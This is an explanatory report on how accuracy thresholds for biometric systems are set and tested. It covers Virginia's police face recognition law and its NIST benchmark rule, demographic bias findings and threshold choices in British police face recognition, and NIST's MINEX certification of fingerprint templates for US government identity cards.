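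A false match limit chosen for single comparisons is too loose for police searches of a whole database. At NIST's mugshot setting of 1 false match in 100,000 comparisons, a search that compared a photo separately with each of a million mugshots would produce about ten false matches on average. If police raised the threshold to eliminate them, the 98 percent score that qualified the software would no longer apply. A one-to-one score is some evidence that an algorithm is good, but it doesn't measure performance on database searches, the task for which Virginia approved the software.

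An algorithm could also qualify through search tests. The heading of the approved list lists the setting for these tests as "R=1, T=0", where R is the rank and T is the match threshold. At this setting, NIST counts a search as a success if the right person comes first on the list of candidates, however low the similarity score. With a threshold of zero, the software always returns someone, even when the person in the photograph is not in the database. These false candidates do not affect the hit rate, because NIST calculates it only from searches for people who are in the database.

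Virginia could have set limits on both misses and false alarms. In NIST's mugshot searches, Neurotechnology's product had a low miss rate at a threshold that also limited false alarms. This suggests that good products would still have met such a rule, at least for mugshot searches. The rule would have fit police practice less well, because investigators usually set no threshold.

The condition about demographic variation might have covered false positives, since "performance" is broad enough to include them, but neither the statute nor the directive specifies which rates to compare. In NIST's 2019 study, false match rates varied far more between groups than miss rates did. An official who compared only miss rates could therefore have found little variation in an algorithm that produced many more false matches for one group.

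### A worked example

Suppose police run 1,000 searches, 600 of them for people who are in the database. With a hit rate of 98 percent, the algorithm ranks the right person first in 588 of those 600 searches and someone else first in the other 12. In the 400 searches for people who are not in the database, the top candidate is always wrong. In total, the top candidate is wrong in 412 of the 1,000 searches.

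The outcome depends heavily on how many of the people are in the database:

| People in the database, of 1,000 searched for | Hit rate | Top candidate right | Top candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 98% | 882 | 118 |
| 600 | 98% | 588 | 412 |
| 200 | 98% | 196 | 804 |
| 600 | 80% | 480 | 520 |

The last row assumes that poor photographs reduce the hit rate. A better algorithm would not help much with the 412 errors, because even one with a perfect hit rate would still return 400 wrong candidates for people who are not in the database. A match threshold would help. Suppose a threshold cuts the hit rate to 95 percent but returns a wrong candidate in only 3 of every 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database. If the software returns nobody in the searches it misses, police get 570 right candidates, about one wrong one, and 429 searches with no result. They lose 18 correct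 identifications but avoid more than 400 wrong ones.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to the wrong candidates. Police may reasonably prefer the longer list if a trained examiner discards nearly all of the wrong candidates within minutes, but they should not if a tired detective treats the first face as the match.

### What human review can repair

An examiner can reject a candidate whose ears, scars or proportions plainly differ from those in the photograph. If the right person comes third on the list, the examiner may notice him, which would recover some of the 12 misses in the example. The act relied on such checks. It required the State Police to include in their model policy a procedure for a second examiner to confirm initial findings, and it required other forces to adopt that policy or write one at least as strict.

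Some errors are harder to catch. The software chooses the most similar face in the whole database, so a wrong top candidate may well look like the suspect, and the resemblance is likely to be closer in a larger database. An examiner can't recover detail missing from a blurred picture. The examiner also usually doesn't know whether the suspect is in the database at all, and so whether any of the candidates could be correct.

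Suppose examiners accept 5 percent of the wrong candidates and reject 5 percent of the right ones. They would pass on about 559 of the 588 right candidates above and 21 of the 412 wrong ones, so about one name in 28 would be wrong. If only 200 of the 1,000 people were in the database, the same examiners would pass on about 186 right names and 40 wrong ones, so more than one in six would be wrong. The 5 percent is invented. The act did not require anyone to measure the real error rate, although the reliability of the whole procedure depends on it at least as much as on the NIST score.

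The act also barred police from citing a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause for a search or arrest warrant, although a defendant could use one as evidence of innocence. Surovell explained that police would need corroborating evidence before applying for a warrant. That requirement protects suspects if the other evidence is independent, such as a fingerprint or phone records. It protects them much less if a witness picks the candidate from a set of photographs, because the software selected that person for resembling the culprit. Leaving the match out of the affidavit may also mean that the judge never learns how the police found the suspect. The act required police to keep records good enough for disclosure in criminal proceedings, so the defence had a way to find out later.

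### Supporters and critics

The Security Industry Association, whose members sell this technology, called the act the most stringent law in the country on police use. Supporters could fairly point out that it set a minimum accuracy, whereas the 2021 ban had let the State Police use any product they liked. Under the new act, a vendor that avoided NIST's test could not sell to any police force in the state. Forces had to publish their policies, the name of their vendor and algorithm, and any outside test results, including differences between demographic groups. They also had to publish how many searches they ran and how many cases a search helped to close. The act prohibited tracking people in public in real time and made it a crime for an operator to run an unauthorised search.

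The ACLU of Virginia, joined by five other organisations, argued in its 2022 letter *Oppose Expanding the Surveillance State* that a NIST score reveals little about how well face recognition works in police hands. It wrote that NIST tests what the vendor submits rather than what police use, and that the test leaves out human review. It also said that police databases are far larger than NIST's, and that NIST had not measured demographic differences on the surveillance images police use most.

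The objection about surveillance images is strong, since NIST's 2019 study contained none. The directive later addressed part of the objection about submitted versions by requiring police to check the version they use. The objection about database size depends on the product. The State Police would have searched Virginia mugshots, and a state of about nine million people is unlikely to have a collection larger than NIST's gallery of 12 million. Clearview's collection holds billions of images, according to Fairfax Connection's *Privacy Advocates Urge Veto*, and NIST's score for Clearview's algorithm does not cover a search of that size.

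The Georgetown Law Technology Review's *Virginia’s Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway* warned that the bill's shortcomings could fall hardest on people of colour, despite the NIST clause. It also called on Virginia to follow Washington State in prohibiting police from identifying people because they took part in lawful activity. No accuracy score can provide that protection, because a system that identifies protesters correctly threatens them more than one that makes mistakes. The ACLU of Virginia opposes all police use of face recognition, so a better test would not have changed its position. Maine and Massachusetts had curtailed police use more directly, as Weiss notes.

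### Reported use and the return of the ban

The act was due to expire on 1 July 2026. Lawmakers told the Department of Criminal Justice Services to analyse how police had used the technology, including how accuracy varied between demographic groups, and to report by November 2025. No police force had reported any use in 2023 or 2024, so the department made no recommendations.

It then surveyed 199 local and campus police departments to find out why, and analysed 154 responses. All but three said they had not used face recognition in those two years, even through another agency or a commercial service. Two of the three had withheld their data to protect continuing investigations, which the act allowed. The third had not known it had to report. The survey did not go to sheriffs' offices, although they could use the software too.

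Of the 151 departments that had not used face recognition, 132 had never considered doing so. Asked why, 67 of them cited a lack of money, 57 had never thought of it, and 37 lacked staff. Difficulty with the state's policy or reporting requirements came up only eight times. One department called the legal requirements "a moving target" and refused to spend money while the legislature might change them again. Another could use the technology through partner agencies if it needed to. Of the 19 that had looked into the technology and decided against it, 13 cited money.

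The Virginia State Police were not using face recognition either. They reported no searches for 2022, 2023 or 2024, and their *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2025) again gives a total of zero. They had stopped using their system in March 2024 and had not replaced it. By contrast, Surovell had attributed 12,000 searches to Fairfax alone. The lack of use means the reported data can't show whether the 98 percent rule prevented or allowed any wrongful arrests.

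Bristol, a city of under 20,000 people on the Tennessee border, started a police face recognition programme on 1 June 2025. Its police use Clearview's algorithm through an account with LexisNexis, a data company, and Biometric Update reports that the state approved the choice of vendor. Only two employees may run searches, and trained examiners must compare the faces by hand. The police chief, Byron Ashbrook, said that officers should treat a result like an anonymous tip. He and the two employees had completed Clearview's two-hour training course. Bristol's precautions concern the parts of the process that NIST did not test.

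The act expired thirteen months after Bristol began. The 2021 text is now back in the Code of Virginia, so local police may not buy or use face recognition unless a statute expressly authorises it. The Code's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* restores the same ban for campus police. The 2021 ban never applied to the State Police, and the section that held them to the NIST clause, the Code's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, was in effect only until 1 July 2026. Its expiry removed their accuracy requirement, and no ban replaced it.

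## British police, a laboratory test and the duty not to discriminate

Virginia set a minimum score for police face recognition by statute, but no British statute does so. British police forces test their systems largely because of the *public sector equality duty* in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010. The duty requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. It concerns how an authority reaches a decision and does not dictate the result or specify an error rate.

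### The Bridges ruling

South Wales Police ran a pilot of *live face recognition*, in which software compares the faces of passers-by with a *watchlist* of people the police want to find. The cameras scanned Cardiff resident Ed Bridges twice, once at a protest. A lower court dismissed his legal challenge in 2019, according to *Bridges v South Wales Police PSED reflections* (Goulding, 2021), written by a lawyer at Liberty, the human rights group that backed the case. Bridges won in the Court of Appeal on 11 August 2020 (*The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable*, 2020).

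The court found breaches of privacy and data protection law, partly because the force had no clear criteria for who could go on a watchlist or where officers could use the cameras. According to PILA's *England and Wales Court of Appeal finds use of facial recognition technology* (2020), the judges wrote that the police "never sought to satisfy themselves" that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. This failure to check broke equality law, though the judges did not find that the software was biased. The force had no access to the manufacturer's information, and Goulding concludes from the ruling that an authority cannot rely on a lack of evidence.

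A force could therefore comply by arranging a proper test and weighing the results. But the judges did not specify how many people to test, what match threshold to use or how large a difference between groups was acceptable, so whoever designed the test had to make those choices.

Forces paused live face recognition for nearly two years after the ruling, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. They kept using face recognition to search the national police database, and searches grew from 3,360 in 2014 to nearly 20,000 in 2021.

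### The 2023 study of live face recognition

In August 2021 the Home Office, the interior ministry, gave London's Metropolitan Police money to test face recognition. The Met and South Wales Police then hired the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to examine NeoFace, an NEC product that both forces used. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes the work.

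The laboratory recruited 405 people, mostly through agencies that supply film extras, with police cadets to cover the under-18s. They walked among the crowds past police cameras in London and Cardiff on five days in July and August 2022. The team later replayed the video through NeoFace with a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs, about 20 times as large as any the police had used. The photographs were divided equally between men and women of Asian, Black and White ethnicity. The larger watchlist produced more false matches, which made differences between groups easier to measure.

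The team measured false positives by counting how often NeoFace matched a volunteer to a stranger's custody photograph in about 4,000 walks past the cameras. It added the volunteers' own photographs to the watchlist to measure true positives.

| Match threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Asian people falsely matched | Black people falsely matched | White people falsely matched |
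|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.60, with looser face detection | 89% | 0.30% | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

White volunteers accounted for 45 percent of the walks, Black volunteers for 29 percent and Asian volunteers for 26 percent. Mansfield found that Black people had significantly more false matches at a threshold of 0.56. He judged the system fair by ethnicity, sex and age at 0.60 and above, and recommended that police use at least 0.60 where operationally possible.

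Mansfield scaled the results down to a watchlist of 10,000 and estimated about one false alert per 6,000 passers-by at a threshold of 0.60. At that rate, a crowd of 30,000, typical of the London test days, would produce about five false alerts.

### How 0.60 became the accepted setting

ID Tech Wire reported that the number was NeoFace's default setting and the one the Met used. It did not come from the equality duty. The Met said the results gave it the confidence to resume live face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, from the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, similarly concluded that at some settings the groups' results did not differ significantly.

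Other forces then cited the study in the documents they write to show that they comply with the duty. Norfolk Constabulary's *LFR Equality Impact Assessment* includes it among the evidence, and Greater Manchester Police's *Equality Impact Assessment (EIA) GMP deployment of live facial recognition technology* (2025) lists it first. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the UK government cited the same testing as evidence that face recognition could soon "effectively eliminate bias in identification".

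The fairness finding applies only at 0.60 and above, so a force that relies on it has to stay in that range. This made 0.60 a de facto threshold for the equality duty, although no court or legislature had chosen it.

The study was an advance on 2017, when South Wales Police had no evidence. It tested the software the police were using, with their cameras, on busy streets, and its results are public. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023) welcomed it as an answer to calls for independent scrutiny. Big Brother Watch (2023), a privacy group that opposes live face recognition altogether, replied that the study confirmed race and sex biases and showed only that police could use settings to mitigate them.

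### Does the evidence support 0.60?

Mansfield counted the system as fair if differences between groups were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain them. A smaller test is easier to pass under that criterion, because with few people even large differences can be due to chance. A non-significant result from a test this small therefore does not rule out a substantial difference.

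At 0.60, with the looser face detection, only seven volunteers had a false match, and none of them was White. If false matches were unrelated to ethnicity, the chance of that would be about 0.55^7, or 1.5 percent. All seven were also aged 21 to 30, an age band that made up about a quarter of the walks. If false matches were unrelated to age, the chance that all seven people would fall into the same one of the four age bands would be about 1 in 4,000. With the stricter face detection, five of the six volunteers with a false match were in that band. These comparisons were chosen after seeing the data, which exaggerates the strength of the evidence, but the figures still fit poorly with the conclusion that 0.60 is fair by ethnicity and age.

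The study's estimates for a typical London watchlist also differ between demographic groups. At 0.60, Mansfield put the false positive rate at about 1 in 4,300 for Black men, 1 in 4,700 for Black women and 1 in 4,600 for Asian men. It was below 1 in 10,000 for White men, White women and Asian women. The better defence of 0.60 is that these rates are all low. There would be about two false alerts among 10,000 Black passers-by and fewer than one among 10,000 White passers-by. Mansfield also counted a system as fair if the differences had no practical consequence, and a police force could argue on that basis, though the argument weakens as police scan more people.

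Higher thresholds would reduce the disparity with a modest loss of correct matches. At 0.64, no volunteer had a false match, and the true positive rate was six percentage points lower than at 0.60 with the same face detection. But the test had only 111 Black volunteers, so the share of Black people prone to a false match against the large test watchlist could still be as high as 3 percent.

The test conditions were also fairly easy. All five days were bright and sunny. The team asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones and photographed them within a day or two of filming, whereas a custody photograph may be years old. The team left people of mixed ethnicity out of the comparison between ethnic groups. According to Essex Police's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026), the force's ethics committee asked for testing suited to the people of Essex.

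Testing against a watchlist of strangers also provides little evidence about how often the system mistakes relatives for each other. In February 2024 the Met's cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a photograph of his brother. Officers questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. The 2023 study included only two pairs of twins, one identical and one fraternal. On still photographs the identical twins scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, so none of the thresholds in the table would have separated them.

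### The national database test

In December 2025 the government published a second study, commissioned by the Home Office, which tested the software that police use to search the national police database. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and the software compares it with about 19 million custody photographs. Police run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office.

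The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports results for this software, made by Cognitec. The laboratory reused photographs from the 2022 data collection, with 401 volunteers and a gallery of about 180,000 images. When the right person was in the gallery, the software almost always ranked them first. The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the gallery and counted how often the software returned someone anyway.

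| False positive rate by group | Threshold 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Women | 41.7% | 18.7% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Men | 23.2% | 7.3% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Black | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| White | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
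| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| *True positive rate, everyone* | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

These thresholds are on Cognitec's own scale and cannot be compared with NEC's 0.60.

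At 0.80, Black women had a false positive rate almost 100 times that of White women. That ratio is very uncertain because the White women's rate is based on almost no errors, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. At 0.70, the ratio drops to about five, but the gap in percentage points is much wider. Someone could therefore make the bias look smaller or larger by choosing whether to report the ratio or the percentage-point gap.

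The risk from a false match falls on people in the police database rather than the person in the submitted picture. Police may treat someone as a suspect because they resemble that person, and those who do are usually of the same ethnicity and sex. The laboratory estimated the ethnicity and sex of the people wrongly matched, assuming the submitted pictures had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as people the police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men made up 27 percent of the wrong top candidates, compared with about 7 percent of arrests. The real proportion would differ because the test gallery, unlike the police database, held equal numbers from each group.

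Real error rates could be much higher than those in the table, because the police database is about 100 times as large as the test gallery. If each gallery-sized part of the database carried the same risk as the test gallery, the overall false positive rate at 0.85 would rise from 0.2 percent to about 19 percent. NIST has found that some algorithms do not behave this way. Blurred pictures also change the scores, and the National Physical Laboratory used mostly sharp, well-posed photographs, so the table is better evidence of the disparity than of how often police get a wrong candidate.

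### Raising and lowering the threshold

Police leaders knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* draws on internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces. Police chiefs received the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the following month after forces complained about getting fewer leads.

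At the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56 percent to 14 percent. At 25,000 searches a month, about 10,500 fewer would return one. In its papers, the council acknowledged the reduction in bias but recorded complaints that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

A potential match is only a candidate, so these figures do not show how many correct identifications the police lost. On the laboratory's good photographs, even raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would lose only about 7 percent of the right people. Potential matches in police searches fell much more steeply, so most of the lost candidates must have been either the wrong people or the right people in poor pictures. These two explanations support opposite conclusions about the decision. Police could distinguish them by checking a sample of the lost candidates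 against the outcomes of the investigations.

Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office and the police chiefs have refused to disclose the current threshold. But the Home Office has said that at the operational setting the software found over 99 percent of people who were in the test gallery. That fits a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, because at 0.85 the rate was 97.4 percent. The department said the bias arises in "a limited set of circumstances", but if the threshold is in that range, those circumstances include ordinary searches.

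Its main defence is human review. A trained user and an investigating officer must look at any potential match, and police must seek other evidence before acting. The police reissued training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how the system was being used. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, according to the documents Wilding and Boffey saw, but no one knows how many people police had wrongly questioned. The laboratory did not test human review, so its figures don't measure how much of the bias reviewers remove.

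Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Met's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that no one had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

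The Bridges ruling required police to look for bias, and in this case they had found it. The equality duty then required them to weigh that finding, but not to keep the fairer threshold. A separate part of the Equality Act prohibits indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A court applying that test would probably want to know how many of the lost leads were correct.

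For live cameras, the laboratory recommended the setting that was already the default, so police gave up nothing by adopting it. For the database, the fairer setting cut the number of searches that produced leads by three-quarters, and police abandoned it within weeks. No law fixed the threshold in either case, so police could choose it according to how much they would lose.

### Replacement software and the courts in 2026

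The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia and planned operational tests for early 2026. It reports that police can use the new software at settings with no significant difference between groups. As with NeoFace, that assurance depends on the setting. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested this algorithm on the same 2022 dataset, which it used again for its March 2026 report on a live system from another company, Corsight (National Physical Laboratory, 2026). Reusing the data makes the products easier to compare, but none of these tests cover groups or conditions missing from the 2022 dataset.

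On 21 April 2026 the High Court rejected a challenge to the Met's live face recognition policy in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). Thompson and Carlo, who directs Big Brother Watch, argued that the policy gave officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The court disagreed because the policy allowed only three kinds of deployment, set criteria for watchlists and required senior officers to authorise each use. The judges considered these rules materially different from those in Bridges.

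Thompson and Carlo did not bring a claim under the equality duty, so the court did not decide whether the 2023 study satisfied it. The judges remarked that the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) argues that the case's narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported on the day of the ruling that the claimants planned to appeal.

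Police use of face recognition still rests on common law powers, general statutes such as the Equality Act and the Data Protection Act, and official guidance. In December 2025 the government opened a consultation on a legal framework for face recognition and other biometrics. Liberty responded that the law should ban live face recognition by default and allow it only for serious needs, with independent authorisation. In June 2026 Big Brother Watch was still urging the Met to stop using the technology until Parliament legislated, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

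The Met is meanwhile expanding its use of face recognition. During a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people walked past cameras mounted on street furniture, and police made 173 arrests. SC Media reported plans to install such cameras in the West End by the end of 2026. In November the Met began a six-month trial that gives 100 officers face recognition on their mobile devices, according to Privacy International (2026).

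Mansfield had tested that kind of use with NeoFace in 2022. When a phone photograph showed someone in the gallery, the software ranked the right person first every time. But police were running these searches without a match threshold, so the software would return candidates even for someone who was not in the gallery. He calculated that a threshold of 0.66 would have eliminated every wrong candidate in the test except the identical twins, and lost only five correct matches out of more than 1,100 photographs.

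## Fingerprint templates for US government identity cards

US federal employees and contractors carry identity cards that give them access to government buildings and computer systems. Fingerprint software for these cards must pass a NIST test that began as research. NIST itself turned it into a conformance test with a written requirement.

In 2004, President George W. Bush's Homeland Security Presidential Directive 12 called for a common identity standard across the government. NIST responded with FIPS 201, the standard for the Personal Identity Verification (PIV) card, and Special Publication 800-76, which specifies the fingerprint data on it. The cardholder enters a PIN and places a finger on a reader, and software compares the fingerprint with the data on the card.

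The card stores a fingerprint as a *template* rather than an image. The template lists the print's *minutiae*, the points where a ridge ends or splits, with the position and angle of each. *Biometric Specifications for Personal Identity Verification* (Grother, Salamon and Chandramouli, 2013), the current version of 800-76, allows up to 128 minutiae per finger, so two fingers fit into 1,574 bytes. But Washington Technology's *NIST* (2006) reported that companies had their own methods of turning images into minutiae and that their systems were incompatible. A card that one agency made with one company's software might not work with another agency's readers.

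A 2004 US standard, INCITS 378, defined a common template format. Nobody knew how much the format would reduce accuracy, or whether software from different companies would find the same minutiae in the same finger.

### The MINEX study

NIST set out to measure this in the Minutiae Interoperability Exchange Test (MINEX), which ran from 2004 to 2006. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security co-sponsored it. Fifteen organisations registered and fourteen took part. The published tables ranked all fourteen, although NIST's *MINEX04 Homepage* says the test was "not designed to rank vendors".

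*Minutiae Interoperability Exchange Test (MINEX)* (Grother, 2006) describes NIST's test, which used four collections of left and right index fingerprints, with 493,418 comparisons of matching fingers and 975,890 of non-matching ones. One company's software made the template for the card, a second company's made the template for the finger on the reader, and a third company's compared the two. Testing the possible combinations of software took 4.4 billion comparisons.

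The table shows the share of genuine pairs that five companies' matching software missed when comparing one finger at a false match rate of 1 in 100.

| Matching software | Company's own template format | Standard format, company's own software throughout | Standard format, card templates from eight companies (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 0.47% | 1.29% | 3.03% |
| Sagem | 0.89% | 1.40% | 2.09% |
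| Cogent | 0.89% | 1.36% | 2.73% |
| Dermalog | 1.89% | 2.51% | 3.88% |
| Bioscrypt | 2.25% | 2.25% | 3.51% |

NEC's software missed nearly three times as many genuine pairs with the standard format as with its own, and more than six times as many when other companies also supplied card templates. Using two fingers offset much of this loss. With both index fingers, the best matcher missed fewer than 1 percent of genuine pairs on templates from 13 of the 14 companies (Grother, McCabe and colleagues, 2006, *MINEX Performance and Interoperability of the INCITS 378 Fingerprint Template*).

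Grother also looked for the cause of the extra errors by plotting where each company's software tended to find minutiae, using 183,525 templates per company. Some plots had grid-like patterns, a sign that the software was putting minutiae in the wrong places. Templates from this software had the right format but caused errors in other companies' matchers. These patterns, the overlap between the areas where two companies found minutiae, and the choice of matcher together explained about 60 percent of the variation in the extra errors. A test that checked only the format would have passed the faulty software, so NIST needed one that measured errors between companies' products.

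### From study to certification

NIST committed to the standard template before it published the MINEX results in March 2006. Its December 2005 draft specification already required interoperable minutiae, and agencies had to start issuing cards by 27 October 2006, according to FCW's *NIST releases biometric data specs* (2005). NIST invited public comments and relaxed a requirement for large fingerprint sensors after an industry association objected. It finished the specification in February 2006, according to Route Fifty's *NIST finalizes biometric specification for HSPD-12* (2006).

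The study supplied the first group of approved products. Eight *template generators*, which turn fingerprint images into templates, worked with six *template matchers*, which compare templates, and every combination missed fewer than 1 percent of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 1 percent. From April 2006, a new product had to meet the same standard when paired with the products already on the list. Under the terms in NIST's *Ongoing MINEX FAQs*, the agency charged no fee, kept the test fingerprints secret, published failures as well as passes, and made companies wait 90 days before trying again.

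The continuing programme was mandated to measure performance for users and vendors and to establish compliance for the PIV card. A company could enter for the measurements alone.

NIST tested the algorithms, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the government's purchasing, kept the list of products that agencies could buy for the card programme. The list had separate categories for template generators and template matchers, according to SecureIDNews' *The biometric backbone of the FIPS 201 ID card program*. Once GSA listed Bioscrypt's algorithms, they were eligible to create card templates and verify cardholders, Security Magazine reported.

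GSA's *FIPS 201 Approved Product List* no longer has either category. It now covers access control systems, their readers and blank cards. NIST still uses MINEX to determine whether fingerprint software complies with the PIV rules, so a buyer checking an algorithm has to consult NIST's list.

### The pass criteria

The 2013 specification by Grother and colleagues sets these accuracy requirements:

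| Product | Fingers used | False match rate | Most genuine pairs it may miss | Products it must work with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template generator | Two | 1 in 100 | 1% | Every certified matcher |
| Template matcher, Level 1 | Two | 1 in 100 | 1% | Every certified generator and its own company's generator |
| Generator and matcher from one company, Level 2 | One | At most 1 in 10,000 | 2% | Each other |

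A generator must also convert every test image into a template in the correct format and never report two minutiae at the same point. It must process 90 percent of images in under 1.3 seconds each, and a matcher must complete 90 percent of comparisons in under 0.1 seconds each. These limits applied to an ordinary PC of 2005, and the testing laboratory was to adjust them as computers improved. NIST has since added limits on average times of 0.5 seconds for generators and 0.01 seconds for matchers.

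Level 1 concerns compatibility between companies. Its false match rate is too high for real use, because one impostor in a hundred would pass the fingerprint check. Level 2 tests accuracy at a realistic setting. It became a requirement for full PIV compliance under MINEX III, which replaced the earlier version of the programme in 2015. Level 2 testing takes more data, and NIST's *MINEX III* puts the workload at about 3 million single-finger comparisons per submission.

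NIST certifies generators separately because a company that is good at making templates may be poor at matching them. In the 2006 results, templates from Neurotechnologija, now Neurotechnology, had the lowest average miss rate across all the matchers, but its own matcher ranked eighth. A company can submit a generator alone, but a company that submits a matcher must also submit a generator, because the reader needs one to process the live finger. To keep the test fair, the matcher must not be able to identify which company made the card template.

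NIST's *MINEX III Compliance Guidelines*, last updated on 11 May 2026, keep the accuracy limits above and add conditions for staying in the test. Plots of a generator's minutiae must not show grid-like patterns without a good reason, which turns Grother's 2006 diagnosis into a rule. Most submissions expire after five years, and each organisation may normally have only two in the test. NIST reserves the right to change these guidelines and keeps the requirements of client programmes such as PIV separate from them.

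### Why a group rule differs from a ranking

NIST ranks face recognition algorithms by their individual error rates, but fingerprint certification depends on how each product works with the others. Grother and colleagues (2006) published the error rates for every pairing, and the results for three of the companies show the difference. The figures again give the share of genuine pairs missed with one finger at a false match rate of 1 in 100.

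| Card template from | NEC matcher | Sagem matcher | Cogent matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC generator | 1.29% | 2.05% | 3.00% |
| Sagem generator | 3.16% | 1.40% | 2.07% |
| Cogent generator | 4.17% | 2.25% | 1.36% |

If each company uses only its own software, NEC ranks first, Cogent second and Sagem third. Suppose a group rule allows no pairing to miss more than 3 percent (the real limit is 1 percent with two fingers). In a first round of testing, NIST's procedure is to find the largest set of products in which every pairing meets the limit. Here that set contains all three generators and the Sagem and Cogent matchers. NEC's matcher is excluded because it misses too many pairs on the other companies' templates, although it ranks first on NEC's own.

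The outcome also depends on who enters first. If NEC's two products were already certified, the Sagem and Cogent generators would fail because of NEC's matcher, while both companies' matchers would pass. The approved list would then have one generator and three matchers instead of three generators and two matchers, even though the error rates are the same. Testing all the first entrants together avoids this problem at the start, but later entrants still have to work with the products already on the list. Each added matcher gives the next generator another test to pass, so certification can get harder while the written rule stays the same. The five-year limit helps by removing old products.

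A group rule suits the cards because an employee can't choose which company's reader is on the door. One bad pairing would lock out people with valid cards, and a good average across all pairings would not help them. Faulty templates are also hard to withdraw once the cards are in circulation.

### What the conversion achieved

The written requirement settles several points that Virginia's face recognition law left open. It limits both false matches and false non-matches, specifies how many fingers to use, and covers only the task of checking a cooperative cardholder against one card. The sample is large enough that chance rarely determines who passes the test. In the earlier programme, each error rate came from 125,000 genuine comparisons, and NIST calculated that a measured rate below 0.954 percent gave 95 percent confidence that the true rate was below 1 percent.

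The government can also trace which software made a template. Each card record contains a number that identifies the vendor and the version of its algorithm, and NIST listed the numbers of the products that passed. An agency can check a card's number against that list instead of relying on the vendor's word. The check is imperfect because vendors assign their own version numbers.

A pass still doesn't predict how often a fingerprint reader will reject an employee. Grother said in 2006 that MINEX was not meant to predict the performance of PIV, because results in use also depend on the surroundings, the number of attempts and how familiar people are with the reader. Error rates also depend on which fingerprints are used in the test. When NIST certified products in the earlier programme, it used only one of the study's four collections. Sagem's single-finger miss rate with its own software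 was 1.40 percent on that collection but 2.63 percent on another, and NEC's was 1.29 percent and 6.77 percent.

These limits matter most when someone uses the certificate for another purpose. NIST lets other programmes and countries require MINEX testing, so a conformance test designed for one use can become a de facto threshold for another. In 2013 Grother and colleagues advised such programmes to think carefully and adapt the specification, warning that accuracy could fall if they used different fingerprint sensors.

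### What it cost

Certification is pass-fail, so a product that misses 0.9 percent of genuine pairs gets the same approval as one that misses 0.02 percent. Grother and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that some certified products were much more accurate than others.

NIST has partly made up for this by also publishing rankings. As of 16 November 2026, it listed the most accurate submissions in two rankings. The leader of one missed about 18 in 100,000 genuine pairs and the leader of the other missed fewer than 1, while the pass mark allows 1,000. After a 2023 test, Neurotechnology advertised its first place among template generators and its margin over the official limits. IDEMIA completed one test in December 2025 and another in April 2026, although a submission normally remains valid for five years. It may have been certifying a new release, but companies do seem to want more than a pass.

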